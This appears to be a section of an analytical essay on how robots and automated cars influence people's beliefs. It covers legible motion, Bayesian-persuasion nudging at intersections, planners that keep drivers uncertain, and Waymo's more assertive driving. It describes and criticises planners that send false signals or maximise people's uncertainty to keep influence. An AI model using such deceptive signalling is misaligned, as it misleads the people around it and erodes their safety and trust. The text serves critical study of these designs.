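legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early on, and can be the time remaining, for example. Suppose an observer glances at a robot's hand four times, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the hand reaches straight for one of two neighbouring objects, her probability for the intended object might be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and then 1, for a score of 0.62. If the hand first swings away from the other object, her probability might be 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and then 1, for a score of 0.84.

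The method doesn't guarantee honesty, because it can also be used to hide a robot's intent. The deceptive arm that hid which bottle it would take minimised the same probability that legible motion maximises. Dragan and Srinivasa write that legible motion doesn't match the observer's expectation but "manipulates it to convey intent". *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes an earlier planner that can produce either legible or obfuscating plans, depending on how it searches.

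Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each moving toward one of two targets. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong guesses scored zero, and correct guesses scored more the earlier they came. The average score was 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, compared with about 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between legible and predictable paths was statistically significant but small (η² = 0.02).

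The theory didn't fit HERB well, because the researchers had assumed that people would expect the robot to reach in a straight line, but many drew a different path. In a follow-up, five people imagined five different paths, and one thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. To calculate which motions are legible, a planner has to assume which ones people consider efficient, and people may disagree about that when the machine is unfamiliar.

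Exaggerating a robot's motion also stops helping beyond a certain point. In a simple case with two goals, the legibility score keeps rising the further the robot swings out, so the planner could choose an absurd path. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, prevent this by capping how inefficient the path can be. In a test with 297 people, legibility rose as the cap was loosened from 0 to 40, then stopped improving. Another 90 people, who saw only the first half of a path, were less confident about the goal with a cap of 320 than with a cap of 40, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither goal.

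A car changing lanes may not need to exaggerate its motion much. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) gives the example of a corridor, where an efficient path to one end can't be mistaken for an efficient path to the other. A drift toward the lane line also signals where the car is going, so a car might make its intent clear enough by starting to move over earlier. But the evidence for legible motion here comes from robot arms and indoor robots, not from cars in traffic.

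The bigger difficulty is that the driver in the merge was already right about the goal. Suppose the car's motion is so legible that she becomes certain its goal is to enter her lane. She still thinks half the cars with that goal would enter even if she held her speed, so her p rises to 0.5 and she brakes. If this car would drop back, its legible motion has made her belief about its goal more accurate but her belief about its conditional policy less accurate.

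### Making the rest of the plan easy to guess

Fisac and colleagues start from an observer who already knows the goal and wants to know how the robot will reach it. They call a plan t-predictable if she can infer the remaining actions after seeing the first t of them. The planner chooses the plan that maximises:

P(remaining actions | goal, first t actions) = exp(−β × cost of the remaining actions) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all ways to finish

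Suppose a robot has to visit several places, and β is 1. After the most efficient first stop, it has two good ways to finish, with costs of 10 and 10.2. The observer gives the lower-cost one a probability of only 0.55. After a different first stop, the two ways to finish have costs of 11 and 14, and she gives the lower-cost one a probability of 0.95. The planner would choose the less efficient start because it leaves less doubt about the rest. Unlike a legible planner, which has a fixed goal to convey, this planner can also choose a different ending that is easier to guess.

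In an online experiment, 200 people saw a robot visit up to two targets and predicted the order of the others. The model's predictions of their success rates correlated closely with the actual rates (r = 0.87). In a second experiment, 14 people steered a small remote-controlled robot to three of the targets before a larger robot got there. They succeeded more often when the larger robot made its first move informative, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the robot when it did this.

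When a robot used its first two moves to make the remaining moves clear, participants predicted those moves well but found the robot's inefficiency frustrating. One complained that the robot "starts out in the worst way and then goes in weird directions".

Fisac and colleagues suggest that a moving robot could choose the narrower of two passages, because there are fewer sensible ways through it. A car could similarly choose to merge where its next move is obvious. This still conveys only one sequence of actions, not how the car would respond if other drivers acted differently.

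### A robot that shows it will yield

*Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) comes closer to influencing people without misleading them. Its robot crosses a room at right angles to a person's path, and she needs to know whether it will let her go first.

The planner models her belief about whether the robot will yield or go first. It assumes she expects a yielding robot not to move straight at her, and a robot going first to keep its normal speed. She compares the robot's motion with both expectations and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. If she believes there is a 0.8 probability that the robot will yield, the model assumes a 0.8 probability that she will act as if she has priority.

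The robot could also send a signal through a vibrating device that she wore: three short pulses if it would yield, and one long one if it wouldn't. In the model, the effect of this signal fades with time:

P(robot will do what it signalled | signal) = (A × exp(−t/M) + 1) / (A × exp(−t/M) + 2)

Here t is the time since the signal, A sets how strongly she believes it at first, and M sets how slowly the effect fades. If A were 8, her probability would start at 0.9 and fall toward 0.5.

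The planner's objective combines the robot's efficiency, the person's effort, safety and a penalty for sending too many signals. It averages this over her possible responses, weighted by how likely her belief makes them:

expected reward = sum over her possible responses of P(response) × reward(robot's plan, response)

This objective does not reward legibility, but the planner still slowed the robot early when its settings gave priority to the person. It predicted that she would then expect the robot to yield, so she would go first.

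Twelve people tried three versions of the robot. One version only avoided collisions, another planned its motion with the model, and the third also used the vibrations. The table shows the averages.

| | Collision avoidance only | Planned motion | Planned motion and vibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passed in front when the robot meant to yield | 33% | 72% | 94% |
| Person passed in front when the robot did not mean to yield | 55% | 50% | 11% |
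| Trust in the robot, from 1 to 7 | 3.33 | 4.58 | 6.58 |

Planned motion helped people recognise a robot that would yield, though slowing early also gave them more room. It didn't help them recognise one that wouldn't yield, perhaps because a robot that keeps its speed looks just like one that hasn't started to slow yet. The vibrations let people tell the two apart. Because the vibrations didn't change the space available, their effect is better evidence that people acted on information about the robot's intent. However, participants had learned beforehand what the vibrations meant, and during practice the researchers told them the robot's true intent after each trial.

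This planner, like the one that misled a person about how many plates a robot could carry, treats her belief as something the robot's actions change. The result was honest here because the robot's settings made it worthwhile for her to go first when the robot meant to let her. The planner picks whichever available signal has the highest expected reward, and the equations allow that signal to be false.

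Motion also worked less well with timid people. They hung back, so the robot sometimes had no need to slow down, even when it was set to give them priority, and they saw less evidence that it would have yielded. A car designed to yield whenever necessary could have the same problem with cautious drivers.

### The prosecutor and the judge

A car that always reveals its intent can make drivers cautious only when it intends to go. A car could make them cautious more often by mixing true and false signals according to a rule it announces in advance. This idea comes from Bayesian persuasion, a theory the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011.

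*Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong, 2025) introduces its work on cars with the best-known example of Bayesian persuasion, which involves a prosecutor and a judge. Both think there is a 0.3 chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, while the prosecutor wants a conviction regardless. The prosecutor can choose how an investigation works but can't lie about its result, and the judge knows what he has chosen.

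Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. But the prosecutor can do better with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Of every 100 defendants, it reports "guilty" for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. When the judge sees that result, she knows the chance of guilt is one half. Both verdicts are then equally good for her, and the example assumes she convicts, so the conviction rate rises to 60%.

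The judge never has false beliefs. She knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent, and she can't do better with the information she has. But the investigation doesn't help her, because she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone. An investigation that revealed the truth would have made her right every time.

The prosecutor has to commit to the investigation before he knows whether the defendant is guilty. If he could change the report afterwards, he would want to report "guilty" every time, and the judge would have no reason to listen.

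### A public rule for nudging forward

Peng and colleagues give an automated car the prosecutor's role. The car and a human driver reach an intersection at about the same time. The car intends either to go or to stop, but the driver doesn't know which. She can drive on without waiting, or be cautious and go only if the way is clear. The car can nudge forward a little or stay where it is. It commits in advance to a signalling scheme, which sets how often it nudges when it intends to go and how often it nudges when it intends to stop.

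With a crash penalty of r = 4, the driver's utilities are:

| | The car goes | The car stops |
|---|---|---|
| She drives on | −4 | 1 |
| She is cautious | 0 | −1 |

The car's utility is simpler. It gets 1 if she is cautious and −1 if she isn't, whatever the car itself means to do.

Let q be her probability that the car will go. Driving on is worth −4q + (1 − q), or 1 − 5q, and caution is worth −(1 − q). These are equal when q is 1/3. If she starts with a probability of 0.2, she drives on unless something raises it to at least 1/3. (As in the judge's case, we assume she is cautious at exactly 1/3.)

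Suppose the car nudges only when it means to go. A driver who fully trusts the scheme is then cautious in 20% of encounters. To make her cautious more often, the car can also nudge some of the time when it means to stop, as long as the nudge still raises her probability to 1/3. If b is the share of stopping cars that nudge:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8b) = 1/3, so b = 0.5

Of every 100 cars, 20 intend to go, and all of them nudge. The other 80 intend to stop, but 40 of them nudge too. The driver is therefore cautious in 60% of encounters, three times as often as under full disclosure, but two thirds of the nudges come from cars that are going to stop.

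### How much trust a nudge needs

Real drivers may not believe the scheme, so Peng and colleagues add a trust parameter θ between 0 and 1. After a signal, the driver's belief is a weighted average:

her new belief = (1 − θ) × her old belief + θ × the belief Bayes' rule gives

Their first theorem gives the minimum trust needed for any signal to change her decision. This minimum depends on how much better her usual action looks before the signal, and on how strongly the most informative possible signal could favour the alternative. Here, driving on is worth 0 and caution is worth −0.8, so driving on is better by 0.8. If she knew the car was going to go, caution would be better by 4. The minimum trust is therefore 0.8 / (0.8 + 4), or 1/6.

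Even if every nudge came from a car that was going to go, a driver with trust of 1/6 would put the probability that the car will go at only 5/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 1 = 1/3. If her trust is below 1/6, no nudge works, and Peng and colleagues say that the car should fall back on a safe policy such as always giving way. The minimum trust needed is higher when drivers are more confident that the car will stop, or when they think a crash would be less bad.

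The second theorem gives the length of the nudge. It assumes that drivers already have intuitions about nudges, and that they think longer ones are more likely from cars that mean to go. Let L(s) be how many times as likely a nudge of length s seems from a car that will go as from one that will stop. The shortest nudge that works satisfies:

L(s) = (1 − λ)(q* − (1 − θ)λ) / (λ(θ + (1 − θ)λ − q*))

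Here λ is her initial probability that the car will go, and q* is the probability at which she becomes cautious. In our case with full trust, L(s) is 2, which matches the announced scheme, where cars that mean to go nudge twice as often as cars that mean to stop. A driver should therefore reach the same belief from her intuitions as from the scheme. Peng and colleagues' simulation assumes L(s) = s/(2 − s), which would make this nudge 1.33 units long.

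Applying the same formulas to less trusting drivers gives this:

| Driver's trust | Stopping cars that nudge | Encounters in which she is cautious | Nudges that come from stopping cars | Length of nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 67% | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 34% | 47% | 58% | 1.49 |
| 0.3 | 14% | 31% | 36% | 1.76 |
| 1/6 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 2.00 |

The less a driver trusts the car, the more honest its signals to her have to be. At the minimum level of trust, full disclosure is the best scheme.

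### The simulated intersection

Peng and colleagues tested the scheme with eight automated cars and eight simulated human drivers on a figure-of-eight track. They used a crash penalty of 3, an initial probability of 0.2 that the car would go, and a trust value of 0.6. Each version ran for an hour.

| What the automated cars did | Collisions | Drivers were cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Never nudged and always gave way | 0% | 0% |
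| Nudged as if drivers had full trust | 20.3% | 0% |
| Nudged for the drivers' actual trust | 0% | 38.0% |

The cars that never nudged sometimes got stuck because they kept giving way. The cars designed for fully trusting drivers nudged 1.45 units when drivers needed 1.64, so the drivers kept going. The cars that were set to go proceeded as if the nudge had worked and hit them, though a real car would presumably check first whether the driver was yielding.

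These simulated drivers follow the formula that the scheme assumes, so the results show that the calculations are right but not that people would respond this way. Peng and colleagues say they still need to test the scheme with people.

The nudge may also physically block the driver as well as signal intent. The simulated cars stop 1.7 units from the centre of the intersection. If the nudge is measured in the same units, a nudge of 1.64 would take the car almost to the centre, where it would be in the driver's way regardless of its intent.

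### Who benefits from the extra caution?

Peng and colleagues compare their scheme with full disclosure only in theory. They count the rise in caution from 20% to about 38% as an improvement in safe driving. But under full disclosure, drivers in their model would already be cautious whenever a car was going to go, which would prevent every collision. The scheme therefore adds caution only toward cars that are going to stop.

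When r = 4, the persuasive scheme leaves the driver worse off than full disclosure. Under full disclosure, her average utility is 0.8, because she waits for the 20 cars that go and drives on in front of the 80 that stop. Under the persuasive scheme, she also waits for 40 cars that were going to stop, and each of those waits gives her 2 less utility than driving on. Her average falls to 0, the same as she would get with no signals.

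If the car's utility matched hers, it would choose full disclosure. It chooses the mixed scheme because its utility counts her caution as good even when it is unnecessary. There could be a reason for this outside the model, such as protecting a cyclist neither of them has detected, but then the car should be designed to account for the cyclist.

The mixed scheme also leaves less room for error than full disclosure, because it raises a fully trusting driver's belief just enough to make her cautious. Suppose the car assumes that r is 4, but for her it is 3.5. She then needs a probability of about 0.36 before she will wait, so a belief of 1/3 isn't enough and she ignores every nudge, including the third that come from cars about to go. Under full disclosure, a nudge would make her certain that the car was going, and she would wait with either value of r.

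### Could real drivers know the rule?

Peng and colleagues call their approach transparent and say it influences drivers "without resorting to deception". They object to cars that stay influential by acting unpredictably, because this hides the cars' intent. (The next section covers how influence fades as drivers learn a car's habits.) Their claim to avoid deception is well founded if the driver knows that only one nudging car in three will go, because her belief is then accurate and the nudge doesn't mislead her.

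Under the behavioural definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, however, a single nudge from a car that is going to stop counts as deception if it makes the other driver act as cautiously as she would if she knew the car was going to go. This is true even if she knows the scheme. I think this is a weakness of the definition, since it would also make the prosecutor a deceiver when the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

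The larger problem is that a driver at an intersection probably won't know the scheme. Suppose she believes that cars creep forward only when they are about to go. After a nudge, she is almost certain that this car will go, when the real chance is one in three. The nudge misleads her even though the rule is public.

Peng and colleagues come closest to an answer in their second theorem, because it matches the nudge to drivers' intuitions. But they assumed those intuitions rather than measuring them, and a mistake in either direction could mislead drivers. If a driver thinks the 1.33-unit nudge is four times as likely from a car that will go as from one that won't, rather than twice, her belief that the car will go rises to 0.5 and she overestimates the danger. If she thinks it is only 1.5 times as likely, her belief reaches about 0.27 and she drives on, although a third of the cars that nudge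 are about to go.

A driver would also find it hard to check that the car keeps to its rule. Suppose a manufacturer announces that half of its stopping cars nudge, but the real figure is 70%. Drivers who believe the announcement would be cautious in 76% of encounters instead of 60%. Of the cars that nudge, 26% would go instead of 33%, and a driver would need to see roughly 180 nudges before that gap reached two standard errors. A regulator with access to the software and driving logs could check much more easily, but would have to check again after each update that affected the rule.

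An honest announcement would also have to cover how the rule depends on trust. Peng and colleagues suggest starting from an average level of trust and later learning each driver's own level. Under that policy, the more drivers trust the car, the more often it will nudge at them when it is going to stop. Drivers who understood this might well trust the car less.

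## What happens when drivers learn the car's habits?

A driver can also learn a car's rule from experience. Suppose all cars of one make drift to the line and drop back if the driver behind holds her speed. She doesn't know this, so she has to estimate what share of them would enter even if she held her speed. At first she considers every share from none to all equally likely, so her estimate is 1/2. Each time she holds her speed and one of these cars drops back, she lowers her estimate. After n such encounters it is 1/(n + 2), so after five it is 1/7. A drift still makes her 60% sure that the car wants her lane, so p, her probability that it would enter if she held her speed, has fallen from 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 to 0.6 × 1/7, or about 0.09. That is below her threshold of 0.1, so she stops braking.

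To learn the car's habits, a driver has to hold her speed sometimes, by mistake or to test the car, or watch how it responds to other drivers. In a simulator, she loses only a few points by testing the car, so people probably learn faster there than on a road.

### How quickly the effect fades

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, measured how long the effect of a planner like the 2016 one lasts. They call a robot's policy influential if it gets the robot a higher reward than its original policy would and the person behaves differently in response. The definition doesn't mention beliefs, so a car that benefits from physically blocking a driver counts as influencing her. A car that drifts by accident and makes her brake counts only if this helps the car.

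In the first study, 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator met an automated car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car's reward rose when the participant slowed down. Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and not crashing. The online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass, while those in the simulator drove.

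The car lost much of its influence within those 12 encounters. Online participants passed it more often in the last encounter than in the first, and participants in the simulator got further along the road (p < 0.001 for both). The online result didn't hold at the roundabout, where people rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

The participants in the simulator had practised without the automated car until they consistently reached expert scores, so they probably weren't just getting better at steering, though they may have been getting better at steering around another car. The car also did worse when they did better, because they scored points for the progress it was trying to prevent.

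### A model in which the driver's strategy changes

The 2016 planner predicts the same response to the same merge every time. Sagheb and colleagues add two hidden variables to the model of the driver. Her current strategy is z, which might be how aggressively she drives. The rule by which she changes strategy is φ, and this can change too:

her action = π(situation, z)

next z = g_s(situation, both actions, z, φ)

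next φ = g_l(situation, both actions, φ)

A first merge might make her drive defensively, which is a change in z. After many merges, she might start speeding up whenever the car nears the line, which is a change in φ. The car can't observe either variable directly, so it assigns probabilities to their possible values and updates them as it observes her driving. It then looks for the actions with the highest total reward over all future encounters. The best plan may therefore skip a merge that would work now but make her harder to influence later.

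The 2016 planner is a special case of this model in which there is no φ and z is the car's actual plan. Neither φ nor z has to be a belief. In one simulation, for example, the driver became more assertive if the car had merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters, and defensive again after a crash.

Sagheb and colleagues then tested the framework with 20 people in the simulator. Each person encountered each of three cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used the 2016 method, another used the same method with random noise added to its actions, and the third used the full framework. All three influenced participants at first, but over time people found ways around the first two. The third held back participants' progress more than either of the others (p < 0.001). It also had fewer collisions at the intersection, but on the highway it had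 no fewer than the noisy car.

Participants also found the third car harder to predict than the others. The noisy car didn't keep its influence, even though the researchers had added the noise to stop people from anticipating it. A car can wobble along its path and still leave no doubt that it will give way, so for the influence to last, the driver probably has to be uncertain about something that affects her decision. The ratings don't prove that this uncertainty caused the difference, since the third car also drove differently.

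### Making people unsure on purpose

In another study, Sagheb and colleagues made uncertainty part of the robot's objective. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower, while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each person had 25 encounters with a drone that used the 2016 method and 25 with one that used this reward:

total reward = task reward + λ × H(her next belief)

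H is the entropy of her belief about the drone's objective, and λ sets how much her uncertainty is worth. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the research, specifies that the belief is about how the robot will coordinate with her, such as whether it aims to avoid a collision. It acknowledges that a robot may "mislead" people to keep its influence. The drone's reward included a penalty for collisions. If she is judging only whether the drone aims to avoid them, the entropy term is highest when she gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, which is badly wrong about this drone.

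The unpredictable drone switched at random between giving way only when the person was very close and giving way from further off, while the standard drone always gave way at the same distance. The unpredictable drone spent less time backing up (p < 0.001), which the researchers took as a sign that people yielded to it more. However, the time a drone spends backing up also depends directly on the distance at which it gives way. The standard drone backed up more in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

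Part of the threat was real, because the unpredictable drone sometimes came closer before it gave way. Someone who disliked having the drone come closer would have a reason to wait even if she knew how often it did so.

In the merge example, the driver keeps going when p is 0.05 but brakes when it is 0.5 or 0.95, so uncertainty makes her more cautious only if she was previously confident that the car would give way. Even then, the effect will fade as she learns how often the car carries out its threat, unless the true value of p is above 0.1.

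A car can also slow drivers down without making them more uncertain. In the 2022 simulations, the car that rewarded uncertainty held back five kinds of simulated driver more than the standard planner did. One of these drivers always responds to the car's actual plan, so the car can't make this driver uncertain. It must have slowed this driver through its actions on the road.

### A planner that weighs influence against trust

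An unpredictable car may keep influencing people but lose their trust. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues tried to balance influence and trust in the lane-change planner described in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*. Their planner allows for drivers whose beliefs about the car change from one merge to the next, which the public signalling scheme of Peng and colleagues does not.

BAIT's model of the driver also has two hidden variables, but here φ is a belief. It runs from 0, if she thinks the car is assertive, to 1, if she thinks it will yield, and it changes slowly over many encounters. Her strategy, z, changes quickly and sets how much weight she gives to making progress and to avoiding a collision. If she thinks the car will yield, the weight on progress rises and she is less likely to let it in. (The model therefore has a belief changing something that looks like a preference, which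 the next section takes up.)

The planner estimates φ partly from how she drives and partly from how the car has just moved. If the car merges forcefully, the planner assumes that she now thinks the car is less likely to yield. The estimate based on the car's motion moves a quarter of the way toward the new evidence at each step, so four steps of the most forceful merging would lower it from 0.8 to about 0.25.

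The planner then adds a cost for what she believes:

belief cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − H)² + 0.2 × φ²

trust cost = 0.9 × H² + 0.1 × (1 − φ)²

H is again entropy, here from 0 when she is certain to 1 when φ is 0.5. Three values of φ show what the costs favour:

| Her belief that the car will yield | H | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
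| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The influence cost is lowest when the driver is unsure what the car will do, while the trust cost is low whenever she is fairly sure, even if she is sure that the car will insist on going first. The trust cost therefore measures how predictable the car is, and the designers assume that drivers will trust a predictable car. The planner considers these costs only for paths that pass a separate test for collision risk and progress with the merge.

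### Thirty drivers and three versions of the car

Mun and colleagues compared three versions of BAIT. The transparent version used only the trust cost (β = 0), and the influence-only version used only the influence cost (β = 1). The third version switched between the two costs from merge to merge, using the influence cost if fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded or if its estimate of φ was above 0.7.

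Thirty people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person faced each version for 20 merges in a row. They then rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the median ratings.

| | Transparent | Switching | Influence-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Felt comfortable | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

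Participants made the most progress along the road with the transparent car, and their progress increased as they learned that it would yield. The switching car held them back significantly more (p < 0.01). Mun and colleagues say the switching car was as effective as the influence-only car because they found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.811), but this doesn't prove the effects were equal.

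Participants trusted the switching car more than the influence-only car, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0128, with a cutoff of 0.0167). Mun and colleagues describe this as preserving trust, but switching seems to have prevented only part of the loss, since the switching car's median trust rating was 3, below the middle of the scale. Participants were also as tense with the switching car as with the influence-only car.

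The study also doesn't show that unpredictability caused the loss. The transparent car tended to yield, while the influence-only car was both harder to predict and more forceful. People might distrust a car that keeps pushing in front of them even if they know exactly when it will.

The researchers also ran the switching version on a small electric vehicle, which merged in front of a human driver in ten successive encounters. The driver consistently yielded. The test shows the planner can run in real time on a vehicle, but it is weak evidence of how drivers in general would respond.

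### Does predictability matter more than what she believes?

Mun and colleagues claim that "predictability, not belief direction, governs influence". They tested this in simulation with a car whose objective favoured making drivers sure that it would be assertive. The simulated drivers made about the same total progress with this car (1,963) as with the transparent car (1,958), and much more than with the influence-only car (1,534). If the direction of drivers' beliefs mattered most, this car should have held them back about as well as the influence-only car did.

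But the simulated drivers' programming largely determined this result. They became cautious when H was above 0.75 and aggressive when it stayed below 0.70 for long enough. H is below 0.70 when φ is below about 0.19 or above about 0.81, so drivers became aggressive whether they were nearly certain that the car would yield or nearly certain that it would force its way in.

This is an odd response to a car that won't yield. In the merge example, a driver who is certain that the car will enter should brake. Mun and colleagues based their rule on earlier findings that people exploit predictable robots. But the predictable drone that Sagheb and colleagues tested always yielded when someone came close enough. People may have exploited it because it yielded, and its predictability may only have helped them discover that it would.

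The test also gave little weight to the direction of drivers' beliefs. If the assertive car used the same weights as the trust cost, its belief cost would be 0.20 when φ was 0.1 and 0.28 when φ was 0.9, so it could have scored almost as well by convincing drivers that it would yield.

A better test would have real drivers encounter a car that is both assertive and easy to predict, since the 30-person study did not include one. If drivers yield to it as often as to the influence-only car, then a car doesn't need to be unpredictable to get drivers to yield.

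Asking drivers what they believe would also help. Mun and colleagues asked participants whether they could anticipate the car, and the median answer was 6 for the transparent version and 4 for the switching one (p = 0.003). But they inferred φ, the driver's belief about how likely the car was to yield, from the driving rather than asking about it. They acknowledge that actions alone are not enough to recover φ, because in their model it affects actions only through z.

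They therefore calculated a reference value for each driver's belief by adding assumptions, including that the belief stays close to the estimate based on the car's own movement. The planner's estimates of φ matched these reference values closely, with a mean squared error between 0.02 and 0.05. But the planner relies on much the same assumptions, so its estimates could match the reference values even if both were wrong about what the drivers believed.

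### A predictable car that people stopped bullying

A car can sometimes make its rule easier to learn and still influence drivers. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people played 20 rounds of an online game in which they and an automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The closer car had the right of way. A participant bullied the automated car by forcing it to back off the bridge when it had the right of way, or by blocking it until time ran out.

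For 18 participants, the car always backed off to avoid a collision. For another 37, it backed off and sounded its horn, but in the next round it took the bridge and blocked the participant for 18 seconds, honking throughout. If the participant then respected the right of way, the car went back to cooperating.

All 16 participants who bullied the cautious car did so more than once. Of the 31 who bullied the retaliating car, 14 did so only once (p = 0.0016). One participant said that a single slow round was enough to show that bullying wasn't worthwhile.

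The payments explain why. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. In the simplified game the researchers used to plan the car's responses, going first instead of waiting was worth about 2 cents. They designed the retaliation to leave the participant with no more than 2 cents in the next round, compared with about 10 for waiting normally, so a participant who bullied the car gained about 2 cents and then lost about 8.

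In this game, a participant who understood the car's conditional policy had more reason to wait, so the car did not need to keep her uncertain about it. A bluff, by contrast, stops working once the driver knows the car will back down.

Cooper and colleagues add that without the horn, participants did not understand why the car was retaliating. They didn't test the horn and the retaliation separately under controlled conditions, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Retaliation would also be hard to justify on a road, because the car would have to recognise a driver it had met before, and blocking her could hold up everyone behind her.

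### Trust after a false signal

A false signal can make later true signals less effective. Suppose a driver has seen a car show a green arrow 30 times and wait every time. If she begins with no idea how reliable the arrow is and counts as before, she gives the next arrow a 97% chance of being true. One false arrow lowers this to 94%. If being hit would be 20 times as bad for her as waiting, she needs a chance above 95% to go, so she stops relying on the arrow. She would rely on it again only after eight more true arrows.

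Real people may be more or less forgiving. Rettenmaier and Bengler staged their false arrow at the end of the experiment, so the crashes show the danger of relying on the signal but not whether people would have trusted the next one. The people who played against Dragan and colleagues' deceptive robot arm trusted it less afterwards. Being fooled in that guessing game had little consequence for them, so a false signal from a car might reduce trust more.

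### Robotaxis that became more assertive

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has changed how its cars behave around other people. A reporter who covered the change told WHRO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that the early cars were "deferential". According to electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), the cars now hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake more quickly.

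Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed the change in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). He said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic, and that it needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. His explanation fits the experiments, but it isn't evidence that drivers had learned to take advantage of the cars.

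Waymo's account of why assertiveness helps is almost the opposite of the case for unpredictable robots. David Margines, another product director at Waymo, said that "being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable", as reported in SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025). He meant that the cars do what people expect of other drivers. If he is right, the change brings the cars closer to the expectations drivers already have, so they have less to learn. Waymo also says that the change made its cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data. (A later recall had other causes. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections.)

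An update like this can also make people's true beliefs false. Suppose a driver has held her speed in front of 30 cars of one make, and all of them dropped back. She now thinks that about 3% of those that want her lane would enter anyway. Then an update raises the true share to 30%. After a drift, p should be 0.18 and she should brake, but she puts it at about 0.02 and holds her speed. If she keeps counting the same way, six cars in a row would have to enter in front of her before she started braking again.

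People may adjust faster if they suspect the cars have been updated. The Wall Street Journal describes a pedestrian, Schreiber, who crossed in front of a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front end. This caught him off guard, and he gave it more weight than his earlier experience with Waymos, concluding that the company had made the cars more aggressive.

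## Is changing a belief different in kind from changing a preference?

A driver who stops braking for automated cars may have learned that they drop back, or she may have stopped minding close calls. In the merge example, the change in belief would lower p, her probability that the car will enter if she holds her speed, and the change in preference would lower her penalty for a car cutting in. Many philosophers and economists also distinguish beliefs from preferences, but the distinction is harder to defend than the arithmetic makes it seem.

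### The case for a difference

The idea that beliefs and desires are different in kind goes back to David Hume. In *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Law describes the modern version as a strict divide, in which no belief gives a person a motive to act without a separate desire. On this view, a driver who expects the car to enter won't brake unless she also wants to avoid a close call. A driver hoping for an insurance payout could expect the same thing and keep her speed.

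Philosophers often explain the divide by saying beliefs and desires have different "directions of fit". Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. The driver's forecast that the car will cut in is like the detective's record, because she should change it if the car stays out. Her wish for a clear lane is like the shopping list, because a car that cuts in doesn't show that the wish was mistaken.

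Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argues that every motivating reason involves a desire. He reasons that to have a motivating reason is to have a goal, that to have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit, and that to be in such a state is to desire. In a later passage that Sobel and Copp quote, he offers a test for telling beliefs from desires. When a driver seems to see a car in the lane, her belief that the lane is clear tends to disappear, while her desire for a clear lane tends to survive and to dispose her to clear it.

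Decision theory makes the same division, between probabilities and penalties. Evidence changes the probabilities through Bayes' rule, but there is no corresponding rule for changing the penalties. Correcting a belief should therefore undo its effect. If a passenger convinces the driver that a gust of wind caused the drift, p returns to its earlier value and she no longer has a reason to brake, though she minds a close call as much as before.

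In *Persuasion*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) sort economists' models of persuasion in a similar way. In belief-based models, a message changes behaviour by changing what people believe. In the models they call preference-based, it changes behaviour independently of beliefs.

Belief-based models, unlike preference-based ones, predict that persuasion will usually work best on people who are unsure. In one study that DellaVigna and Gentzkow review, households that had never bought a new yogurt responded to an extra weekly advertisement as much as to a 10-cent price cut. For households that had bought it, the advertisement's effect was a fifth as large and not statistically significant. The drivers who became harder to influence after a dozen encounters with the same automated car fit this pattern, although they may also have learned to steer around it.

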